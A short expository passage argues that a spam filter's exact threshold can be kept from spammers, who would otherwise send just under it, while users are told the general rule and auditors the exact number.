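Secrecy is easier to justify for a spam filter. If spammers learn that the filter blocks accounts for sending 50 identical messages an hour, they will send 49. The company can tell users that it limits repeated messages and give the exact number only to auditors. A user blocked by mistake for sending 60 identical party invitations can still learn that the repetition caused the block.
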